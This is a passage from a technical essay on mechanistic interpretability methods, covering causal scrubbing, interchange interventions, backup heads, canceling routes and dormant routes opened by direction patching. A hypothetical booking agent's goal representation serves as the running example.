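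An account can also claim that a part uses information it doesn't use. Suppose the part that supposedly compares prices always adds 3 to Alder for "cheapest" and 3 to Birch for "fastest", whatever the list contains, and the goal has no other route to the answer. Alder is cheaper on three lists out of four, so this agent is right three-quarters of the time. The claim that the part compares prices still scores 100%. The algorithm replaces the list states only with others that have the same cheaper courier, and the replacement makes no difference because the part doesn't use the list. The goal state that the part receives still favors the right courier three-quarters of the time.

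Scrubbing can catch an account that leaves out something the network uses, but it may not catch one that includes something the network does not use. To find out whether the prices matter, the researcher must test a narrower account in which the comparison part depends only on the goal. This account also scores 100% for the agent that ignores prices. For an agent that compares prices and has no side channel, random lists would reduce the average margin from 3 to 0.75, a score of 25%.

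Redwood Research lists further limits. Scrubbing cannot distinguish two variables that are perfectly correlated in the dataset, and it can test a claim only if the dataset contains suitable replacements. An account can also score too well because it leaves out parts that work against the behavior. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name in the indirect-object task. Replacing their outputs can improve performance, which offsets the loss from replacing other parts missing from the account.

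### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes replacements that should leave performance unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes a replacement that may change the output, then compares the result with the account's prediction. Interchange interventions are part of a theory called causal abstraction. The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, presents this theory as a common foundation for patching, mediation analysis and causal scrubbing.

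The theory starts from an alignment between the network and a simpler causal model. Each variable in the simpler model gets its own set of network variables, and a function translates their values, for example from a list of activations to "cheapest". In plain symbols, the simpler model is a correct abstraction if

τ(N with intervention i) = H with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. N is the network, H is the simpler model, τ translates the state of the network, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the simpler model.

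In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs one prompt while setting a chosen variable to the value it takes on another prompt, and does the same in the simpler model. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the two outputs agree. In the courier example, the experimenter could run a "cheapest" prompt in which Alder is cheaper and copy in the list states from a prompt in which Birch is cheaper. Under an account based on comparing prices, the answer should then be Birch, but the agent that ignores prices still answers Alder.

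The two tests detect different mistakes. The table shows the result each would give for an account in which the goal acts only through a comparison of the couriers. Alder is cheaper on three out of four lists, and the prompts for the swaps are drawn in those proportions.

| How the agent works | Loss recovered by scrubbing | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the couriers | 100% | 100% |
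| Compares them, with a weaker direct push from the goal | 75% | 100% |
| Follows the association and ignores the list | 100% | 75% |

In the second row, the comparison always outweighs the direct push, so every swap gives the answer the account predicts. Comparing logits instead of answers would reveal the extra influence. In the third row, scrubbing misses the problem because it never compares the network's output with the account's, as a comment on Redwood Research's post also points out. Even without patching, a researcher could notice that this agent books the wrong courier on a quarter of the prompts. But if Alder were cheaper on every list, the agent would make no errors.

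Interchange interventions still depend on the choice of alignment. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford article on this line of work, acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure. *Causal Abstraction* extends the method to variables spread across many neurons, so an experimenter can swap a direction in activation space instead of a whole head. Training can find such directions automatically, but a learned direction may overstate the effect of the network's own processing.

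### Comparing accounts

Even when a detailed account scores high, other accounts may score equally well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns several claims about circuits into statistical tests, including minimality, the claim that a circuit contains no unnecessary connections. A published circuit for completing the documentation of computer functions passed this test. But for two of the circuits in the study, removing 20% of the connections barely affected how well they approximated the full model, so their ability to reproduce the model's behavior was weak evidence that those connections belonged in the circuits.

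A search may find several different circuits that reproduce the behavior about equally well. *ScrubID* measures how much the best candidates disagree, how much the result changes when the search is repeated, and how often a part is necessary in one candidate but not in another. Its case studies include identifying indirect objects, comparing years, and induction.

An account can also leave much unspecified, as with the indirect-object circuit. When Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, applied causal scrubbing to it, he scrubbed the attention heads outside the circuit but allowed all MLP layers on every path within it. The original study had not examined the MLP layers, so even a perfect score would not have shown what they do. Shlegeris later described Redwood's results on this task as mediocre.

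For a booking agent, leaving the MLP layers free would be a serious gap, because they could contain either the comparison or the side channel. A researcher who claims that the goal affects the agent's behavior through a comparison should also score an account without the comparison, using the same prompts and baseline. If the two accounts score equally well, the high score is not evidence that the agent compares anything.

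## When parts interact or stand in for one another

An experimenter can measure the effect of every patch correctly and still misjudge how much a part of the network matters. This can happen because another part may take over when the first is removed, two routes may push the answer in opposite directions, or a part may work only while another is active.

### Three patterns with two parts

Suppose the booking agent's goal state reaches the answer only through two parts, P and Q, and changing the goal from "cheapest" to "fastest" switches both. The table shows how far the logit difference moves toward Birch when the experimenter switches neither, one or both. The last column gives the interaction, the part of the total effect that appears only when both switch.

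| Pattern | Neither | Only P | Only Q | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Cancellation | 0 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Joint dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the backup pattern, Q contributes only when P does not. Starting from the run with both switched, putting P back reduces the effect by 1, although P can produce 3 alone. Putting Q back does not change the effect, so Q looks irrelevant.

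With cancellation, switching one part at a time finds both effects, but the total effect of 0.5 is misleading because it makes the goal state look as if it hardly matters. With joint dependence, switching either part alone does nothing, but once both are switched, putting either one back removes the full effect of 3. The two losses add up to 6, twice the total effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup to an OR gate, where either input is enough, and joint dependence to an AND gate, which needs both. Restoring parts one at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate, and corrupting them one at a time does the reverse. Finding all the parts of a circuit that contains both AND and OR gates therefore requires both methods. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) introduces a third type of gate, for parts whose effects add up, and proves that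 both methods recover it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads when they disabled the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these backups compensate for the loss. Removing the three copying heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the copying heads while freezing the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

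Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing, because removing either has no effect. Their method measures each head's effect with the copying heads in place and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the growth depends on which heads are missing. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve tests on several groups of heads, the rank correlation between this growth and the repair each head actually carried out averaged only 0.12.

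Compensation of this kind, called self-repair, occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and would otherwise be an obvious explanation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for single heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied widely from token to token, and later parts sometimes added back more than the head had contributed.

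Self-repair can occur without a backup component that takes over the removed one's work. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to normalization. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes another source in the indirect-object task. Some heads normally lower the score of the name that the copying heads favor, and they do so less when the copying heads are removed.

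The booking agent may normally use prices and still book the right courier after a researcher removes the heads that carry them. Other heads may then carry the prices, or the association between "cheapest" and Alder may be enough to produce the answer without the price comparison, even if it contributes little in ordinary use.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces these difficulties to the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by this definition neither throw was a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle,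 but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption.

Strictly applied, the test would miss Suzy's throw in the second case too. In networks, the test can still detect the part that was removed, because backups usually make up only part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backups in the Hydra work restored about 70% of the original effect, which leaves about 30% visible. With preemption, the researcher can also start by removing the known part and seeing what else begins to matter. With overdetermination, no single removal changes anything, so the researcher has to search over sets of parts.

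At the time of writing, Mueller knew of no demonstration of strict overdetermination in a large language model, and noted that contributions usually add up instead. Additive contributions can look like overdetermination if one counts only changed answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images that conflict with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from prior knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 heads changed the answer, removing any one head alone did not. But removing single heads still lowered that answer's logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so each head contributed, and the answer changed only when enough of them were missing. In PaliGemma 3B, where one head had most of the effect, the corresponding figure was 35.3%.

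### Routes that cancel

Mueller also discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. In mediation analysis, the boulder has a negative direct effect on survival and a positive indirect effect through the ducking, and the two cancel.

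*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons like this in the language model Pythia-12B. The paper tested a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each part, all at once, and the method badly underestimated the effects of some important neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so their indirect effects must have offset most of the direct ones. When large direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can be larger than the total effect. These two neurons were extreme cases, since the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77 among parts with any direct effect.

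The cancellation tended to depend on the pair of prompts, so for the booking agent it is worth computing the direct and indirect effects separately for each courier list. As with causal scrubbing scores, an average can also hide a route that helps on some lists and hurts on others, so the researcher should record each effect's absolute value.

### A bypass around every mediator

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that interaction should be expected in almost any patching experiment on a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every mediator. When the experimenter patches one head, the stream still contains what the earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer added on the original prompt, and the later layers take the sum of this and the patched output as input. The earlier states affect the answer both through the head and around it, which makes them recanting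 witnesses in the sense of Avin and colleagues.

A calculation illustrates the earlier bound on the interaction. Suppose the later layers turn a total change of z into a change of 3z + z² in the outcome. If the mediator and the bypass each contribute a change of 1, each has an effect of 4 alone, but together they have an effect of 10, so the interaction is 2, or 20% of the total effect. If each contributes 0.5, each has an effect of 1.75 alone and together they have an effect of 4, so the interaction falls to 0.5, or 12.5% of the total effect.

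The interaction is zero when the later computation is linear. It can also be zero when that computation is nonlinear, as long as the effects of the mediator and the bypass add. This happens if one later part takes input only from the mediator and another takes input only from the bypass.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the role of distance by gradually moving the outputs of six GPT-2 heads from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved each head's output. To study the effect of additivity, they examined 129 small transformers made with Tracr, a tool that converts hand-written programs into network weights and stores each variable separately in the residual stream. In 99 of them, no mediator had any measurable interaction. Researchers use such models to test methods for finding circuits, so a method can do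 well on these tests without having to handle interaction.

In ordinary language models, choosing the pure or the total indirect effect can change which attention heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Model | Change between the two prompts | Rank correlation |
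|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 XL | Starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

The first three rows come from the same model, and the second and third also come from the same task. So a researcher could get nearly matching rankings or quite different ones, depending only on which names they use in the second prompt.

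### Heads with two different scores

The indirect-object circuit is useful for studying these differences because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles, partly by removing whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of sentences, where the second sentence of each pair had three unrelated names. L9H9 below means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect |
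|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the right name's score | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Inserting L9H9's normal output into the run with unrelated names raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of the 144 heads. Removing that output from the normal run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the rest of the network compensates for most of the loss, and by this measure the head ranks twelfth. Removing L9H6 even improves performance slightly.

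L5H5 shows joint dependence. Its output carries information about a repeated name, which is useless in a sentence without one. In the normal sentence, later heads rely on that information, and removing L5H5 lowers the metric by 1.082.

A negative interaction shows that the rest of the network makes a head less important, but not which parts are responsible. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like the copying heads and have negative interactions. We would expect them to matter more when the copying heads are removed, but for three of them the difference was at most 0.02. L11H2 accounted for more than half of the total gain across all eight heads. It normally lowers the logit difference by 0.36 but raises it by 0.24 when the copying heads are missing.

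### How removing fewer heads can cost more

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed heads in groups by replacing their outputs with those from the sentence with unrelated names. Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Removing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75, and lowered it more than removing all the heads did on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

When all the heads are gone, the last position receives no information about the original names, because only heads move it between positions. The model therefore loses its whole preference of 3.68 for the right name.

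When only the circuit is removed, the other 118 heads still receive the original sentence, along with the circuit's altered outputs, and they push the answer toward the wrong name. Removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. With the circuit intact, removing the same 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they normally contribute to the correct answer. Measured as reductions in the logit difference, these two effects are −1.08 and 1.44, and the interaction between the groups is the first minus the second, −2.52. Up to rounding, the separate effects of removing each group and the interaction sum to the effect of removing both: 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67.

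If removing a supposed goal circuit destroyed the agent's performance, some of the damage could likewise come from the rest of the network reacting to the altered circuit. Removing components one at a time can also understate their combined effect. In the circuit that compares years, removing one MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the next lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, although Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain.

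### Should researchers remove the interaction?

The argument for removing interaction from a part's score is that the score should describe that part. If L9H9's score depends on other heads, it is hard to say what L9H9 contributes, and a ranking of heads mixes each head's own effect with the effects of others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a fully modular description requires controlling for interaction.

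They object that the obvious remedies lose important parts. Ranking by the pure indirect effect removes the interaction, but it pushes eight of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name out of the top 26. Making the two sentences more alike also reduces the interaction, but when the names are merely swapped, even the total indirect effect leaves out all four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5. Keeping the interaction, however, drops the four backup heads that resemble the copying heads from ranks 4 to 12 down to ranks 15 to 128.

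Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interaction as a separate finding, as some epidemiologists do. This seems right for goal representations, since a goal that determines which facts the model uses should interact with those facts. But their evidence that interaction reveals a head's role comes mainly from one circuit, whose groups of heads have unusually distinct functions. They warn that in other circuits an interaction may be a mixture of several relationships.

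A single interaction score can also be zero when parts work together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a system with three inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If one input is random, the other two no longer help predict the output. Some standard scores are therefore zero for every pair of inputs, although the output depends on all three.

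Aghilar and colleagues replace the single score with three numbers for each part. The first is the part's smallest gain in any context. The second measures redundancy and is the part's gain when acting alone minus its smallest gain. The third measures synergy and is its largest gain minus its gain when acting alone. For P in the two-part table, these numbers are 1, 2 and 0 under backup, and 0, 0 and 3 under joint dependence. The drawback is the number of runs, since ten parts have 1,024 combinations.

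### Checks for a goal representation

Patching in both directions can show whether parts interact or stand in for one another. In the earlier example, the heads that carry prices and times had a pure indirect effect of 1 and a total indirect effect of 3.5, which suggests that their effect depends on something that reaches the answer by another path. If the two values had been reversed, the researcher should have looked for a backup. If the goal state's total effect is near zero, the direct and indirect effects may be canceling each other out.

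The next step is to remove parts in groups. After removing the heads that seem to carry the goal's influence, the researcher measures the remaining parts again, as Gong and colleagues did, and freezes any that have become more important to see whether performance drops further. The researcher should compare the result with the effect of removing random groups of the same size from the same layers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, chose five GPT-2 heads on one set of data and tested them on another against 1,000 random draws. The chosen heads clearly had larger effects (p = 0.001), but the evidence that they were specific to the task weakened from p = 0.078 to p = 0.274 in a larger rerun. Huang also points out that overwriting a slice of an attention layer's final output would spoil such a test. This programming error does not remove a head, because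 the layer has already mixed the heads' outputs by then.

Finally, it helps to vary the contrast between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when exploring and a wide range of changes when confirming an account. For the booking agent, the researcher could pair "cheapest" with "fastest", then with "cheapest that arrives this week", then with a request that states no preference. A head that matters only for the last pair may respond to the presence of any preference rather than to a particular one.

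## When the intervention opens a route the model does not use

The checks for backups and cancellation assume that a patch affects the output through routes the network normally uses. But a patch can also put the network into a state that no prompt produces, and may then affect the output through a route that is normally inactive. If a patched state for "fastest" switched the booking agent to Birch in this way, the effect would be real, but it would not show that the agent's goal normally affects its choice there. Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts would not help, because both would be effects of the artificial state.

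The risk of opening a route the model does not use is greatest when the experimenter patches a single direction, because the resulting activation is a mixture of two runs, whereas a whole patched activation comes from a real run.

### A dormant route in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network that takes one number, x, and has three hidden neurons:

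h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input. Neuron h₃ carries the input to the output. Neuron h₁ also varies with the input, but it is disconnected because its weight in the output is 0. Neuron h₂ is dormant because it is 0 on every input, although changing it would affect the output.

To patch along a direction v, a vector of length 1, the experimenter measures how far each run's state extends along v and moves the receiving run's state by the difference:

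patched state = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h′ is the state in the run that supplies the value. For example, we can patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the normalized sum of the h₁ and h₂ directions, from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1. The states in these runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their components along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2, so the patch changes the state by (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0).

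| What the experimenter patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along v gives the output for an input of 5, although h₃ is still 1. The difference in h₁ between the runs determines the size of the change, and patching along v adds half of that change to h₂, which then affects the output. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that v represents the input.

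### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The layer-8 MLP sits between the heads that pass on the repeated name's position and the copying heads that use that position, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

The researchers looked for the position information there using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it makes the model behave as a hypothesis predicts, in this case as though the two names had swapped places. They also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on new names and a new sentence template.

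They then split each direction into a connected and a disconnected part. The MLP layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on later parts of the model. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later part, so there they defined the connected part as the part that the copying heads' queries can read.

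The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average, and a negative value means the patch strengthened its preference for the right one.

| What the experimenter patches | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
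| Its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, raised it by 8%. Removing the direction's disconnected part also eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, so Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation.

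Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search on an MLP layer with random weights, adding the resulting change to the real layer's output. The direction they found lowered the logit difference even more. The existence of such a direction therefore depends more on the layer's position in the model than on what it has learned. Information from the residual stream enters the layer and causes its activations to vary along some disconnected direction, and some connected direction nearly always has the intended effect on the later heads through the output matrix. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a model that communicate. In the booking agent, that would include any MLP layer between the goal state's origin and the heads that respond to it.

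### Does a dormant route count as a discovery?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say a well-supported case of this kind would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They argue that the states a network reaches on real inputs also vary in disconnected directions, so a good representation can have a large disconnected part.

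They apply the split to the three-neuron network to show that it can reject the right direction. The connected part of the h₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it raises the output by 0.8 instead of 4, or 20% of the effect. This assumes the connected part keeps its length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, restores the full 4. But v also gets the full 4 after rescaling, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The split therefore cannot pick out the right direction in this network with or without rescaling, although a layer with 768 outputs can have many more connected directions.

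Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of the model share this signal, so a part that moves the logit difference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. But the choice of measure does not explain the main discrepancy, because the whole layer moved the logit difference in the opposite direction.

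Another possibility is that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching one direction separates them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for any particular layer, but they think it is unlikely to be common, because even random weights produce such directions. They also concede that whether a direction counts as "dormant" depends on the axes used to describe the state. Rotating the axes of the three-neuron network can make v the direction that carries the signal. In a transformer, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

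For a goal representation, much of this dispute depends on which claim the experimenter wants to make. A dormant route is good evidence that a change at that place could redirect the agent. The patch alone does not support the claim that the agent's goal redirects it that way in ordinary use.

### Why learned directions overshoot

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w contain the amount by which the output changes per unit of change in each number of the state. To first order, which means ignoring curvature, a change v in the state moves the output by w · v. If Δ is the sum of two perpendicular parts, v₁ and v₂, then

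w · Δ = w · v₁ + w · v₂

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

In the three-neuron network, where the equation is exact, Δ is (4, 0, 4), w is (0, 2, 1), and the whole state raises the output by 4. The single direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. Patching along it raises the output by about 8.3, and the remaining part of the change would lower it by 4.3. The output becomes 9.3, although the other run's input was only 5. In general, if θ is the angle between Δ and w,

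largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This ratio is about 2.1 in the three-neuron network, where θ is 72°. As θ approaches 90°, the whole state's effect approaches zero, but the halfway direction still has an effect.

The training objective determines whether a method ends up near that direction. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises, so it rewards a larger effect even after the patch has matched the effect of switching the entire input. A squared error that targets the effect of the full switch penalizes overshooting.

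Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy and squared error as objectives in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They patched the last layer's output at the final position, where copying the whole state gives exactly the total effect. With cross-entropy, patching the learned direction produced more than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When they changed only the objective to squared error, starting from the same initial directions, the effect differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%.

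Deeper inside six smaller models, directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, they changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Training directions with squared error to match the total effect still made their effects too large inside the network, because each place normally produces only part of the total. Training them to match the effect of copying the whole state at the same place removed most of the excess.

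Much of the excess came from changes in attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole state at that word in layer 10 produced about 10% of the total effect, while patching along the learned direction produced 86%. Patching along the direction made a later head attend much more to the word, and freezing all later attention patterns reduced the direction's effect to 9%. This is a particular hazard in research on goals, because a goal may also steer the computation by changing where heads attend. A shift in attention after a patch does not establish that the goal normally causes that shift.

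A direction can be correct even if intervening on it has a larger effect than intervening on the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. We still cannot infer from the excess how strongly the model itself uses the information.

### States outside the normal range

Directions that come from simple averages can also open unused routes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network that sorts states into classes A and B. The A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of its three hidden units outputs

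h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, or 0 if this is negative

and is 0 on all four states. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two output 0, and the network answers A. The patch has produced the expected answer through a unit that no natural A state activates. When Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, the network no longer answers A. (The plain average of the A states fails as well, another reason for caution with averages.)

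A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to produce a third answer, C. After the patch, a signal of 0.75 is enough. Similarly, a booking agent with a patched goal state might choose the right courier on every list the experimenter tries but do something unrelated on lists the experimenter did not try.

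Grant and colleagues measured how much patched states differed from natural ones under three common methods: adding average differences, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and DAS. All three produced states outside the usual distribution. This can be harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on the claim being tested. They then added a penalty to DAS that keeps each patched state close to natural states with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty made the states more natural without reducing accuracy. In artificial tasks, the penalty also helped the learned directions work on new classes. The penalty reduces the risk of opening a route the model does not use, but does not eliminate it.

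Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching along a direction can open a route the model does not use, even though it never moves the state farther than copying the whole state does. Checking only the size of a change would therefore miss some cases.

### Alignments that fit almost anything

Some methods search for a function that translates the network's states into the variables of a proposed algorithm, and score it with interchange interventions. The more flexible this function is, the weaker the evidence a high score provides. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted function can align any network that performs a task with any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can produce every output.

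The problem also arises in practice. On the indirect-object task, flexible nonlinear functions reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The researchers scored the functions on held-out prompts, so an ordinary train-test split did not expose the problem. Linear functions scored nearly perfectly only once the model had learned the task.

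Restricting the search to linear functions helps, but *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear functions can also combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable in the account. In one of its cases, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even a correct match may not locate the variables, since *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each one. A nonlinear search that "finds" a goal variable in the booking agent should therefore also be run on a copy of the agent with random weights.

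### Checking a goal direction

Suppose a search has found a direction in the booking agent that seems to represent "fastest" as opposed to "cheapest". The experimenter should first copy the whole state at the same place from a run with the same courier list and the other request. If the whole state moves the logit difference by 4 and the direction moves it by 6, the extra 2 is no evidence about how strongly the agent uses its goal. If the whole state has no effect, the direction's effect is no evidence that the agent uses that place. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also copying the state together with one other region of the same layer, in case it has an effect only in combination, and repeating the patch with attention frozen. Comparing the direction with the whole state detects the problem in the GPT-2 case but not in the three-neuron case, where v and the whole state both raise the output by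 4.

Random directions can test whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the booking, if each random change is made as long as the candidate's change. Without this rescaling, the additivity result implies that the average effect of patching along a random direction is the whole state's effect divided by the number of dimensions. For an effect of 4 and 768 dimensions, that is about 0.005, which almost any candidate would exceed. If the candidate's effect is no larger than that of the rescaled random changes, as with the edit that failed to redirect the maze agent's next move, the experiment has not demonstrated a specific effect. A larger effect may still come through a dormant route, because training selects directions that move the output. Repeating the search in a layer with random weights is a more demanding control.

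For a direction in an MLP layer, the next step is to remove the disconnected part, rescale what remains, and patch again. A large drop in the effect suggests that the original patch relied on a dormant route, but given Wu and colleagues' objection, it is not conclusive on its own. It also helps to check how much each part varies between ordinary "cheapest" and "fastest" prompts. In GPT-2, the disconnected part of the MLP direction separated the two kinds of sentence much better than the connected part, as one would expect of a dormant route.

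The remaining test compares the patched state with states from many unpatched prompts, including prompts with different couriers and paraphrases such as "Keep the cost down". The experimenter checks whether the patched state resembles these natural states and activates the same later units. The three-neuron case fails because h₂ is 2 in the patched state and 0 on every real input. If the patched state lies outside the natural range, the experimenter can move it to the nearest natural state and see whether the booking still changes. The value along the direction should also change with the request on prompts that were not used to find the direction, and it should come from parts of the network that read the request. Makelov and colleagues confirmed the equivalent for their residual-stream direction, whose value comes from the heads that pass on the repeated name's position.

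## A worked case: a planned word and the text that leads to it

A model may represent a word several tokens before writing it. The planned word is a small goal, and the text in between may or may not lead up to it. An experimenter can replace that text by typing something else, which is much easier than replacing the result of a comparison inside the network.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later than the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. The paper's example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning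 only, because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

In mediation analysis terms, the representation of the word is the treatment, the text in between is the mediator, and whether the word appears is the outcome. Forward planning requires only a total effect. Backward planning requires the representation to change the text. If the new text leads to the word, there should also be an indirect effect through that text.

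### A rabbit at the line break

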